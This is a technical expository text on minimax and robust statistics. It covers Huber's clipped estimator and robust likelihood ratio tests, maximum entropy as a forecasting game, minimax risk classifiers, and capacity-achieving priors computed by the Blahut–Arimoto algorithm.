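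The sample mean does badly in this model. Its variance, multiplied by the sample size, is 1 when all the errors are standard normal. If 5 percent of the errors instead have a standard deviation of 10, it rises to 5.95, and more extreme contamination can make it arbitrarily large.

### Clipping the residuals

Huber looked for a better estimator T among those that solve

sum over i of ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0

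for some function ψ. Taking ψ(x) = x gives the mean, and taking the sign of x gives the median. His solution lies between them. It leaves x alone between −k and k and replaces anything beyond with −k or k.

Suppose k = 1.4 and the measurements are 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.9 and 20. The mean is 12. Huber's estimate is 10.35, because the last residual counts as only 1.4. Changing the 20 to 2,000 would raise the mean to 408 and leave Huber's estimate unchanged.

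In large samples, the variance of T is about V/n, where

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

and the expectations are over the errors. V isn't linear in F, so the minimax theorems for expected loss don't apply directly. However, one can check directly that a saddle point exists.

Start with nature's reply to the clipped ψ. A contaminated observation contributes at most k² to the average of ψ², and it cannot lower the average of ψ′ below zero because ψ never decreases. For every H, therefore,

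V(ψ, F) ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′]]².

The two sides are equal when H puts all its weight beyond ±k.

The clipped ψ must also be the best reply to one such distribution. If the error density f is known, the best choice in large samples is maximum likelihood, which uses ψ = −f′/f. Its variance is 1/I(F), where I(F) = ∫ f′(x)²/f(x) dx is the Fisher information from Bickel's result on bounded means. Setting −f′/f equal to the clipped function and solving for f gives

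- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
- f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k) exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. The middle is normal and contains no contamination. The tails are exponential and lie above (1 − ε)φ, and the difference is the contamination. Each tail has a total probability of (1 − ε)φ(k)/k, so the whole density integrates to 1 if

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

With this k, the estimator and the distribution F₀ are best replies to each other. It follows that no F in the model has less Fisher information than F₀, because

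1/I(F) ≤ V(ψ, F) ≤ V(ψ, F₀) = 1/I(F₀).

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gives the same construction for any symmetric central density whose logarithm is concave and suitably smooth.

| Contaminated share ε | Cutoff k | V of Huber's estimator, clean data | V of Huber's estimator, worst case | V of the median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
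| 5% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

At ε = 5 percent, accepting about 5 percent more variance on clean data keeps V at or below 1.256, whatever the contamination.

The least favorable distribution has much lighter tails than Huber had expected, because extreme outliers are easy to recognize. In F₀ at ε = 5 percent, the contamination is densest about 2.5 standard deviations from the center, where normal errors also occur. Contaminating errors of exactly ±100 would give Huber's estimator the same V as F₀, 1.256. They would not be least favorable, because someone who knew about them could discard every observation more than 50 away from the median and reduce V to 1.05.

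### When the contamination is lopsided

Without the symmetry assumption, all the contamination can lie far out on one side, and Huber's estimator at ε = 5 percent then has a bias of about 0.088 however large the sample is. This bias exceeds the standard error with more than about 160 observations. Loh proves that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. At ε = 5 percent, the median's bias is at most 0.066.

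*Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General* (2009) objects that Huber's approach considers only variance and sets bias to zero. It favors a theory in which the share of contaminated data shrinks like 1/√n, so that bias and standard error stay comparable. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, keep the share fixed, allow asymmetric contamination, and minimize criteria that combine bias and standard error.

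The least favorable distribution also depends on the kind of departure from normality. Suppose the data may follow any symmetric distribution whose cumulative probabilities are all within ε of the normal ones. Loh reports that the least favorable density is then proportional to a squared cosine near zero, normal farther out, and exponential in the tails.

### A test that one observation cannot overturn

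*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) applied the same idea to choosing between two hypotheses. The standard test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold, so a single extreme ratio can determine the result.

Suppose the data are normal with variance 1 and a mean of either −1 or 1, so that the likelihood ratio of an observation x is exp(2x). Four observations at −1 and one at 5 have ratios whose product is 7.4, which favors a mean of 1. Huber's test clips each ratio to lie between c′ and c″ before multiplying. For 10 percent contamination, these bounds are 0.25 and 3.97, and the product becomes 0.016, which strongly favors a mean of −1.

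The clipped ratio is the exact likelihood ratio of two other distributions:

- q₀ = (1 − ε)p₀ where p₁/p₀ ≤ c″, and (1 − ε)p₁/c″ elsewhere;
- q₁ = (1 − ε)p₁ where p₁/p₀ ≥ c′, and c′(1 − ε)p₀ elsewhere.

The clipping points make both densities integrate to 1. Each distribution is a contaminated version of its own hypothesis, with the contamination placed where it looks most like evidence for the other hypothesis. The two distributions form a *least favorable pair*.

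To see why, take any threshold t between c′ and c″. Under a contaminated version of p₀, the probability that the clipped ratio exceeds t is at most

(1 − ε)P₀(ratio > t) + ε.

The distribution q₀ reaches this bound because all its contamination lies above c″. It does so for every t at once, and a similar argument covers q₁. With n independent observations, the logarithm of the test statistic is a sum of n clipped terms. Since q₀ makes each term as likely as possible to exceed any given level, it does the same for the sum. The same pair is therefore least favorable for every threshold and every sample size. (With more than about 41 percent contamination, some distribution would satisfy both hypotheses, and no test could tell them apart.)

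Without contamination, the standard test's error probability falls roughly as exp(−0.50n). In the worst case at 10 percent contamination, the robust test's error probability falls roughly as exp(−0.17n), so it needs nearly three times as many observations to reach the same error. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that when a least favorable pair exists, the required sample size is, up to constant factors, one divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the pair's two distributions, a measure of how little they overlap.

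If the data are clean, the robust test's error falls like exp(−0.42n), still more slowly than the standard test's. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) criticizes minimax tests for losing power in this way when the data are easier than the worst case. It develops tests that aim for the best rate against whatever distribution produced the data.

### Huber and Strassen's condition

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition under which one pair is enough. For a set of distributions, let w(A) be the largest probability that any member gives to the event A. The condition is that

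w(A ∪ B) + w(A ∩ B) ≤ w(A) + w(B)

for all events A and B. A function w with this property, along with some continuity requirements, is a *2-alternating capacity*. If it holds for both hypotheses, a least favorable pair exists.

Under this condition, a single distribution in the set can attain the upper probability of every event in a nested family. The events where a likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold t are nested, so one distribution can be worst for every t.

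Contamination sets meet the condition. As Buja explains, their upper probability is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every nonempty event A. The two sides of the inequality are equal if A and B overlap, and otherwise the right side is larger by ε. According to Huber and Strassen, all the neighborhoods in common use at the time met the condition, including those that bound the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event).

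They also called the condition necessary "in a certain sense". Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, explains that the condition is necessary for a set to have a least favorable distribution against every possible single alternative, but that a particular problem can have a least favorable pair without it. Suppose a normal mean lies between −2 and −1 under one hypothesis and between 1 and 2 under the other. The normal distributions with means −1 and 1 are then a least favorable pair, although these sets do not satisfy the condition.

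### When the hardest distribution depends on the sample size

Without such a pair, the hardest distribution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green with equal probability under hypothesis 1. Under hypothesis 0, it follows one of two patterns:

- Pattern X: red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1.
- Pattern Y: red and green with probability 0.35 each, and blue with probability 0.3.

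Suppose also that the two hypotheses are equally likely. After one flash, the best test between hypothesis 1 and pattern Y is wrong 35 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for pattern X. After three flashes, the error rates are 17 percent for Y and 20 percent for X. Pattern Y is harder at first, but a single blue flash identifies it, and the chance of seeing at least one grows with the sample. Mixing the two patterns doesn't help, because the hardest mixture also changes with the sample size.

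A similar result holds when the user bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each hypothesis. Levy (2007) derived the saddle point in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*. His test flattens likelihood ratios close to 1 instead of clipping extreme ones as Huber's does. The solution for a single observation requires a randomized rule, and Gül (2026) notes in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* that such tests usually lose their robustness with more than one observation.

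Gül therefore considers how fast the error probability falls as the sample grows. For densities g₀ and g₁, it falls roughly like the nth power of the smallest value, over u between 0 and 1, of

D_u = ∫ g₁(x)ᵘ g₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ dx.

The chosen pair makes this smallest value as large as possible. Gül derives the pair for sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and some related measures, up to a few constants found by solving equations numerically. The resulting test has the best guaranteed rate, but the pair need not be least favorable at any particular sample size.

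Gül's *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) connects finite-sample and asymptotic robustness. If a pair is least favorable for one observation, it is least favorable for every sample size and also maximizes D_u for every u. A user can therefore solve the large-sample problem first and check whether the maximizing pair changes with u. If it does, no pair is least favorable for all sample sizes. The pair changes in Gül's examples where the user knows only bounds on the mean and mean square, or on the probabilities of certain intervals, so the tests in those examples are robust only asymptotically.

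More complicated decisions may have no single least favorable pair, even when the sets of distributions are well behaved. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation* (Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir, 2026) considers problems such as radar, where the user decides whether a target is present and, if so, estimates its position. Performance is measured by a weighted sum of false alarms, missed targets and squared estimation errors. Sion's theorem guarantees a saddle point for any fixed weights, but different weights can lead to different least favorable distributions, because the distributions that make detection hardest need not make estimation hardest.

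In another version, the user minimizes the estimation error while keeping both error probabilities below set limits. The right weights then depend on the least favorable distributions, which depend on the weights, so the algorithm updates them alternately until both stop changing. Reinhard and colleagues note that tests among three or more hypotheses have the same difficulty, because there is more than one kind of error.

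### A model the user need not believe

Maximum likelihood with errors assumed to follow F₀ gives the same estimate as Huber's estimator on every sample. In that sense, the robust estimator is an ordinary model-based estimator whose assumed error distribution has exponential tails instead of normal ones.

The two users would still disagree about the data. At ε = 5 percent, F₀ puts about 20 percent of errors more than 1.4 from the center, compared with 16 percent for a normal distribution. If 16 percent of a sample of 10,000 measurements fell that far out, the believer would have to give up the model. Huber's user would not have to give up anything, because the normal distribution is also in the contamination set and the limit of 1.256 on V holds for every distribution in the set. The believer would also calculate a standard error from F₀, whereas Huber's user can estimate E[ψ²] and E[ψ′] from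 the data and often report a smaller standard error.

The choice of procedure doesn't identify a unique model either. Frank Hampel derived Huber's estimator without a least favorable distribution. As Loh explains, he assumed normal errors and minimized the variance while limiting how much any one observation can influence the estimate. For testing between means of −1 and 1, Gül finds that 10 percent contamination leads to the same clipped test as a total variation bound of about 0.089, although the two least favorable pairs differ. Between the clipping points, the total variation pair keeps the original normal densities, while the contamination pair scales them down by 10 percent. Someone using this test could have started from either the contamination set or the total variation set, and need not believe that the data follow any of the four least favorable distributions.

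## Maximum entropy as protection against the worst case, from 1979

Huber assumes that the user has a nearly correct model of the data. Sometimes the user knows only an average or two, such as the mean score of a die over many throws, and must still assign a probability to each face. Many distributions match what the user knows. The *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes promoted from the mid-1950s, is to choose the one with the highest entropy.

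The *entropy* of a distribution P with probabilities p(x) is

H(P) = −sum over x of p(x) log p(x).

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. With natural logarithms, a six-sided die's entropy ranges from 0, if one face is certain, to log 6 ≈ 1.792, if all faces are equally likely.

Entropy also has a meaning in terms of loss. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities q and loses −log q(x) when x occurs. This *log loss* is zero for an outcome the forecaster called certain and infinite for one they called impossible. With logarithms to base 2, it is roughly the number of bits that the best code for q uses to record x. If the outcomes follow P, the expected log loss of q is

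H(P) + sum over x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best forecast is therefore P itself, and its expected loss is the entropy of P. So the distribution with the most entropy is the hardest for a forecaster who knows it, which makes it least favorable.

Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, describes a game between an observer and nature. The observer picks a code, and nature picks any distribution consistent with what the observer knows. The observer's loss is the average code length. If the consistent distributions form a convex set and their entropies are bounded, the upper and lower values of the game both equal the supremum of those entropies, and the observer has exactly one optimal code. This holds even if no distribution in the set attains the supremum.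 Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) argue that the equilibrium of this game is a more basic principle than maximum entropy, which covers only nature's side.

### The proof for a known mean

Suppose the user knows only that some quantity t(X) has mean τ, and let Γ be the set of all distributions with that mean. Grünwald and Dawid give a proof in three steps:

1. Find a distribution P\* in Γ of the form p\*(x) = exp(a + b t(x)). Under mild conditions there is one, since b can be set to give the right mean and a to make the probabilities add up to 1.
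2. The log loss of the forecast p\* is −a − b t(x). Every distribution in Γ gives t(X) the mean τ, so the expected loss is −a − bτ under all of them. One of them is P\*, under which the expected loss is H(P\*), so p\* is an equalizer rule with constant loss H(P\*).
3. For any P in Γ, H(P) is the lowest expected loss that any forecast has under P. It is at most the loss of p\*, which is H(P\*). No distribution in Γ therefore has more entropy than P\*.

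The forecast p\* and the distribution P\* therefore form a saddle point. The logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential in p\*, so the loss is linear in t(x) and its expectation depends only on the mean of t. The robust forecast lies in Γ, although the forecaster could have stated a distribution outside it.

For a real number with mean 0 and variance 1, the same argument gives the standard normal density. Grünwald and Dawid point out that a forecast can be Bayes for this distribution without protecting against the worst case. Halving the density at the two points 1 and −1 leaves the distribution unchanged, so the altered forecast is still Bayes for the normal distribution. But if the true distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of those points, which also gives mean 0 and variance 1, the altered forecast's expected loss is log 2 higher than that of the original density.

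### A die with mean 4.5

A fair die has a mean of 3.5. If the user knows only that a die has a mean of 4.5, the maximum entropy probabilities rise by a factor of 1.449 from each face to the next. The table also gives the answers for two other losses, which the next part explains.

| Face | Least favorable, log loss | Least favorable, Brier score | Least favorable, zero-one loss | Robust guess, zero-one loss |
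|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The first distribution has entropy 1.614. Forecasting it gives a log loss of 3.283 − 0.371x when face x comes up, which averages 1.614 for any die with mean 4.5. This holds whether the die shows only 4s and 5s, or shows a 1 three times in ten and a 6 otherwise. A forecaster who treats the die as fair loses 1.792 on every throw.

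If the user knew only that the mean was at least 4.5, the robust forecast would not change, but its expected loss would no longer be constant. For a die with mean 5, for example, the expected loss would be 1.428.

### An entropy for every loss

Grünwald and Dawid define a generalized entropy for any loss function L as the lowest expected loss possible under P:

H(P) = min over actions a of E[L(X, a)], with X distributed as P.

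For squared error, the generalized entropy is the variance. In the estimation problems discussed earlier, with a prior in place of P, it is the concave function that mirror ascent maximizes. If there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and Γ is closed and convex, then the value of the game equals the highest generalized entropy of any distribution in Γ. A robust act also exists if, for instance, the user has finitely many actions to randomize over.

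The least favorable distribution therefore depends on the loss as well as on what the user knows. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's loss is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome (1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others), and the entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This loss is linear in the probability stated for the face that came up, so the solution for the die is linear instead of exponential:

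p(x) = 1/6 + (2/35)(x − 3.5).

This distribution has an expected Brier score of 0.776 for every die with mean 4.5. But under log loss, its expected loss can be 1.942, more than from treating the die as fair, because it gives face 1 a probability of only 0.024.

Under zero-one loss, the user names a face and loses 1 if it is wrong, so the entropy is 1 minus the highest probability. For a mean of 4.5, the entropy is largest, at 0.75, when faces 3 to 6 are equally likely. Naming any one of those four faces is a Bayes act, but none of these acts is robust, because for every face there is a die with mean 4.5 that never shows it. A user who always names the same face could therefore be wrong every time.

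The user therefore has to randomize with uneven odds. If the user picks evenly among the four faces, the guess is wrong 84 percent of the time for a die that shows 2 with probability 0.375 and 6 otherwise. Under the robust strategy in the table, the user guesses face x with probability 0.1x − 0.2 when x is 2 or more. For a die with mean 4.5 that never shows a 1, this guess is right with probability 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, so it is wrong 75 percent of the time.

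### When the robust act is not an equalizer

The robust guess has an error rate of 0.75 minus a tenth of the probability of a 1. It does slightly better if the die sometimes shows a 1, so it isn't an equalizer. As in the estimation problems, the loss can be lower where the least favorable distribution puts no weight, which here is face 1.

Grünwald and Dawid show that this is the general pattern when the user knows a mean. Apart from some boundary cases, the robust act's loss is linear in t(x) on outcomes that have positive probability under the least favorable distribution, and can fall below that line on other outcomes. If that distribution gives every outcome positive probability, the robust act is an equalizer. Log loss meets this condition because its least favorable distribution has an exponential form, which is never zero.

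The Brier score doesn't always meet this condition. Suppose the outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, with a known mean of 0.8. The linear formula would give −1 a negative probability. The least favorable distribution instead gives the outcomes probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 0.32 in the worst case, but only 0.24 if the true probabilities are 0.1, 0 and 0.9.

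### Logistic regression as a robust rule

The same argument applies when the user predicts a label Y from features X. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, consider every joint distribution that matches the training sample in the distribution of the features and in the average product of each feature with the label. They put no restriction on the form of the prediction rule.

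Suppose the labels are 0 and 1. Logistic regression gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−b · x)), where b is a vector of coefficients and x includes a constant. Its log loss is

log(1 + exp(b · x)) − y(b · x).

The first term depends only on the features, whose distribution is fixed, and the second depends only on the products of features and label, whose averages are fixed. The expected loss is therefore the same for every distribution in the set, whatever b is. Unless a linear rule can separate the two labels in the sample, maximum likelihood gives a b for which the model's probabilities reproduce the sample averages. The fitted model therefore belongs to the set, and the last step of the proof applies as before.

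Ordinary logistic regression is therefore the robust rule for this set, and its average loss on the training data is also its worst-case loss. Farnia and Tse credit Adam Berger and colleagues with proving the link between logistic regression and maximum entropy in 1996. If the average products may differ from those in the sample by up to ε, the fitting problem gains a penalty of ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a common form of regularization. With squared error in place of log loss, the same approach gives least squares, or the lasso if the penalty is included.

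With zero-one loss it leads to a new classifier, which Farnia and Tse call the maximum entropy machine. For labels −1 and 1, it predicts 1 with probability (1 + b · x)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so it randomizes when x is near the boundary between the classes. Allowing randomization makes the minimax problem convex, whereas finding the deterministic linear rule with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable. The machine had a lower error than a support vector machine, a widely used linear classifier, on five of six standard datasets, including census data, where its error was 17 percent against 22. On the sixth, chess endgames, its error was 7 percent against 3.

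### Minimax risk classifiers

Fixing the distribution of the features makes these problems easy to solve but weakens their guarantee. New cases rarely have exactly the same features as the training cases, so the true distribution is normally outside the set the guarantee covers. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020) drop this condition and constrain only averages. They call the resulting rules *minimax risk classifiers* and show that logistic regression and the maximum entropy machine are special cases in which the feature distribution is fixed.

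Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, develop the version that minimizes the worst-case probability of error. Let Φ(x, y) be a list of numbers computed from the features and the label, τ its average in the training sample, and λ a list of tolerances. The uncertainty set contains every distribution under which the average of Φ is within λ of τ. If λ comes from confidence intervals with 95 percent joint coverage, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95 percent.

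The classifier gives label y a probability of at least Φ(x, y) · μ − φ, where μ is a vector of weights and φ is the smallest number that keeps these probabilities from adding up to more than 1 for any x. Averaging over any distribution in the set shows that the probability of error is at most

1 − τ · μ + φ + λ · |μ|.

Training chooses μ to minimize this bound, and the minimum equals the worst-case error of the best rule. The last term of the bound penalizes weight on quantities whose averages the sample estimates poorly. The robust guess for the die has the same form as the best rule, with no features, Φ equal to the face, μ = 0.1, φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.

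Mazuelas and colleagues compared the minimax classifier, which randomizes its predictions, with a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation. Across ten datasets, the minimax classifier had an average error of 19.7 percent and the support vector machine 17.1 percent. A deterministic version of the minimax classifier, which always picks the most probable label, averaged 17.4 percent. Randomizing is optimal against the worst distribution in the set, but on these datasets it mostly added errors. The computed bound was typically within about 5 percentage points of the actual error for the randomized classifier and about 10 for the deterministic one.

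In those experiments, however, the tolerances were only 0.3 standard errors. An interval that narrow contains the true average of a single quantity about 24 percent of the time, and Φ had about 2,000 components, so the true distribution was almost certainly outside the set. The bounds were therefore good estimates of the error but not guarantees. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that a bound fails by at most the amount by which the errors in the averages exceed the tolerances, weighted by |μ|. They find that tolerances wide enough for a high-probability guarantee are often too wide for training a good classifier, and suggest using the wider tolerances only to compute a separate bound after training.

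### Conditioning on new information

An old objection to maximum entropy, for which Grünwald and Dawid cite Teddy Seidenfeld and Jos Uffink, is that it conflicts with Bayesian updating. Suppose someone throws the die with mean 4.5 and truthfully announces whether the result is even or odd. The user then forecasts the face under log loss. After the announcement "even", there are at least three candidates:

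| Method | Face 2 | Face 4 | Face 6 | Largest expected loss, judged before the throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition the maximum entropy distribution | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.587 | 1.089 |
| Choose a robust plan before the announcement | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | 1.051 |
| Guard against every distribution still possible | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |

The worst die for the robust plan lands only on even faces and still has a mean of 4.5, so the plan forecasts that die's probabilities. The third method gives the three even faces equal probabilities because, once the user hears "even", a mean of 4.5 over all throws no longer rules out any distribution on those faces. The last two rows show the planning and conditional versions of the Gamma-minimax criterion, and neither gives the same forecast as conditioning the maximum entropy distribution on "even" by Bayes' rule.

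Treating the mean itself as the new information also causes trouble. With outcomes −1, 0 and 1 and no constraint, maximum entropy gives 0 a probability of 1/3. Once the user learns the mean, it gives 0 a probability of 1/(1 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ) for some b, which is less than 1/3 unless the mean is 0. But a Bayesian's present probability must equal the expected value of their later probability. A Bayesian who planned to apply maximum entropy after learning the mean would therefore have to be certain in advance that the mean was 0.

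These results are less surprising if the maximum entropy distribution is only a robust forecast, since each forecast protects against a different set of distributions and none has to be anyone's belief. But that defense requires accepting the worst-case criterion, which doesn't determine whether to plan ahead or wait for the announcement. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize either principle. They say that people who already accept robust Bayes methods might see the link as a justification for maximum entropy, but that minimax methods have problems of their own. The conflict with updating also carries over to their generalized entropies, and they quote a referee's remark that they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality" instead of resolving it.

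## Priors that maximize information and prediction under log loss, from 1979

A maximum entropy forecast protects against every distribution that matches a few averages. Suppose the user instead has a set of fully specified models, such as all possible biases of a coin, and knows that one of them produces the data but not which. The user has to predict a sequence x one symbol at a time under log loss. Multiplying the probabilities given to the symbols that occur yields a probability q(x) for the sequence, and the total loss is −log q(x).

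Even a forecaster who knew the true model p_θ would have an expected log loss equal to the entropy of p_θ. The *redundancy* of q at θ is the expected loss beyond that, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_θ from q, D(p_θ‖q). In data compression, it is the average number of extra bits a code uses because its designer did not know θ. In this section, the risk is redundancy, and the goal is to find the q that minimizes its largest value over θ.

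### Redundancy and capacity

For a prior w, let m be the mixture that gives each sequence its average probability under w. The average redundancy of any q then splits into two parts:

sum over θ of w(θ) D(p_θ‖q) = I(w) + D(m‖q), where I(w) = sum over θ of w(θ) D(p_θ‖m).

Only the second part depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q = m. The mixture is therefore the only Bayes rule for w, and I(w) is the lowest average redundancy. I(w) is also the *mutual information* between the parameter and the data, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameter from seeing the data. The least favorable prior maximizes I(w), so it is the prior under which the user expects to learn the most about the parameter.

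Engineers had already studied the same maximum. If a sender chooses θ and a receiver sees x, the largest possible mutual information is the *capacity* C of the channel between them. The *redundancy-capacity theorem* equates C with the smallest worst-case redundancy. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits it to Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko. Davisson and Leon-Garcia also published a proof. According to *Comments on "A source matching approach to finding minimax codes"*, they acknowledged that Gallager had the result earlier in unpublished work.

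Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, give a short proof that also covers this case. Let w\* be a prior that attains the capacity, and m\* its mixture. Suppose m\* had redundancy above C at some parameter θ′. Moving a small share t of the prior's weight to θ′ changes the mutual information at the rate

D(p_θ′‖m\*) − C

when t is near zero. This rate would be positive, so w\* would not have attained the maximum. The redundancy of m\* is therefore at most C everywhere. Its average under w\* is exactly C, so it must equal C at every parameter that has positive weight. Conversely, any prior whose mixture meets these two conditions attains the capacity, by the guess-and-check argument used for estimation problems. Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other losses.

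Log loss also removes the ties that made least favorable distributions useless for finding some robust rules. The average redundancy of m\* under any prior w is at most C, so the split above gives

D(m‖m\*) ≤ C − I(w).

If w nearly attains the capacity, its mixture must be close to the minimax predictor in this sense. All priors that attain the capacity have the same mixture.

A minimax rule can perform poorly in ordinary cases, as the minimax estimate of a coin's bias did after 10,000 tosses. Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a result that limits this weakness for redundancy. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) explains that their result implies the minimax code is close to the best possible for most parameters as well as for the worst one. However, "most" is measured by the capacity-achieving prior, which may put little weight on the parameters that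 a particular user thinks likely.

### One toss and two tosses

For a single toss of a coin with unknown bias, the least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on a coin that always lands tails and 1/2 on one that always lands heads. The mixture predicts heads with probability 1/2. Its redundancy is one bit for either of these coins and less for every other coin, falling to zero for a fair one. The capacity is therefore one bit. A uniform prior gives the same prediction but isn't least favorable, because its mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

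With two tosses, the least favorable prior adds a fair coin. It gives probability 15/34 to the coin that always lands heads, 15/34 to the coin that always lands tails, and 2/17 to the fair coin. The resulting mixture gives probability 8/17 to two heads, 8/17 to two tails, and 1/34 to each sequence with one head and one tail. Its redundancy is log₂(17/8), or about 1.09 bits, for each of these three coins and at most that for any other coin.

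After one head, this predictor gives a second head a probability of 16/17. The first prediction of 1/2 adds one bit of excess loss if the coin always lands heads, and none if it is fair. The second prediction has to favor the always-heads coin to make the total expected excess loss equal for both coins.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Few problems have priors this simple. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published an algorithm for computing them in 1972. For a finite grid of parameters θ₁, …, θ_K, it works as follows:

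1. Give every parameter a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Compute the mixture m for these weights.
3. Compute the redundancy Dᵢ of m at each θᵢ, using natural logarithms.
4. Multiply the weight of θᵢ by exp(Dᵢ), and divide all the weights by their new sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the largest Dᵢ is close to the weighted average of the Dᵢ.

The average in step 5 is the mutual information, so the capacity for the grid lies between that average and the largest Dᵢ. The update has the same form as mirror ascent for the bounded normal mean, but uses exact risks and a step size of 1.

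That step size comes from the algorithm's derivation, which *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) describes as an alternating maximization. Consider

J = sum over i and x of wᵢ pᵢ(x) log(g(i|x)/wᵢ),

where g(i|x) is any rule for assigning probabilities to the parameters after seeing x. For fixed weights, the best g is the posterior distribution, and J then equals the mutual information. For fixed g, the best weights are proportional to exp(sum over x of pᵢ(x) log g(i|x)). Substituting the posterior for g gives step 4. Neither half of a round can lower J, so the mutual information never falls.

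For two tosses and the three coins above, equal starting weights give a mutual information of 0.98 bits and a largest redundancy of 1.26 bits. After one update, the weights are 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39, the mutual information is 1.06 bits, and the largest redundancy is 1.17 bits. With further updates, both quantities converge to 1.09 bits.

### Large samples and Jeffreys's prior

Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior in 1946 that doesn't depend on how one parameterizes the model. Its density is proportional to √det J(θ), where J(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how quickly the distribution of the data changes with θ. In 1979, José Bernardo recognized that capacity had a meaning in Bayesian statistics and called the capacity-achieving distribution a *reference prior*, according to Clarke and Ghosal's *High dimensional reference priors*. Ibragimov and Hasminsky had shown in 1973 that,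 in large samples, this distribution is Jeffreys's prior.

The reason is visible in an approximation for n independent observations and d parameters. If the prior has a smooth density w, the redundancy of its mixture at θ is about

(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log(√det J(θ) / w(θ)).

A higher prior density w near the true parameter θ lowers the redundancy. Where the Fisher information J(θ) is large, the data narrow θ down to a smaller region, so the density must be higher to give the same redundancy. Making w proportional to √det J(θ) equalizes the redundancy for all parameter values.

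Clarke and Barron made this precise in 1994. In the form that Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, restate, the minimax redundancy over a closed and bounded set K inside the parameter space is

(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log ∫_K √det J(θ) dθ + o(1),

where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. Jeffreys's prior on K attains this value in the limit, so it is asymptotically least favorable.

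For a coin, Jeffreys's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1/2)/(n + 1). As n grows, the least favorable prior for the coin's bias converges to this prior under log loss, whereas under squared error it concentrates around 1/2. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight on strongly biased coins than on nearly fair ones.

The restriction to K matters because the approximation fails near the boundary. For 100 tosses of a coin that isn't too biased, the formula gives a redundancy of about 2.93 bits. If the coin always lands tails, the redundancy under Jeffreys's prior is 4.15 bits. This difference of about 1.2 bits remains however many tosses there are. Xie and Barron removed it with a sequence of priors that put slightly more weight near the ends and approach Jeffreys's prior as n grows.

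### Discrete priors as simpler models

For a fixed amount of data, the least favorable prior is usually discrete. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) explains this with the argument about analytic functions used for the bounded normal mean, but with redundancy in place of squared-error risk. If the mean is between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior has five points. As the data improve, the prior has more points, and the gaps between them shrink faster than the measurement error does.

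They interpret this prior as a way of choosing a simpler model. When data are scarce, most of its weight lies on the edges of the parameter space, where some parameters take extreme values or equal one another. One of their examples is a radioactive source made of two isotopes with unknown decay rates, measured at two times. When the measurements are very noisy, the prior allows only rates of zero or infinity. With less noise, it adds points where the two rates are equal, which reduces the model to one parameter. It uses the full two-parameter model only when the measurements are precise.

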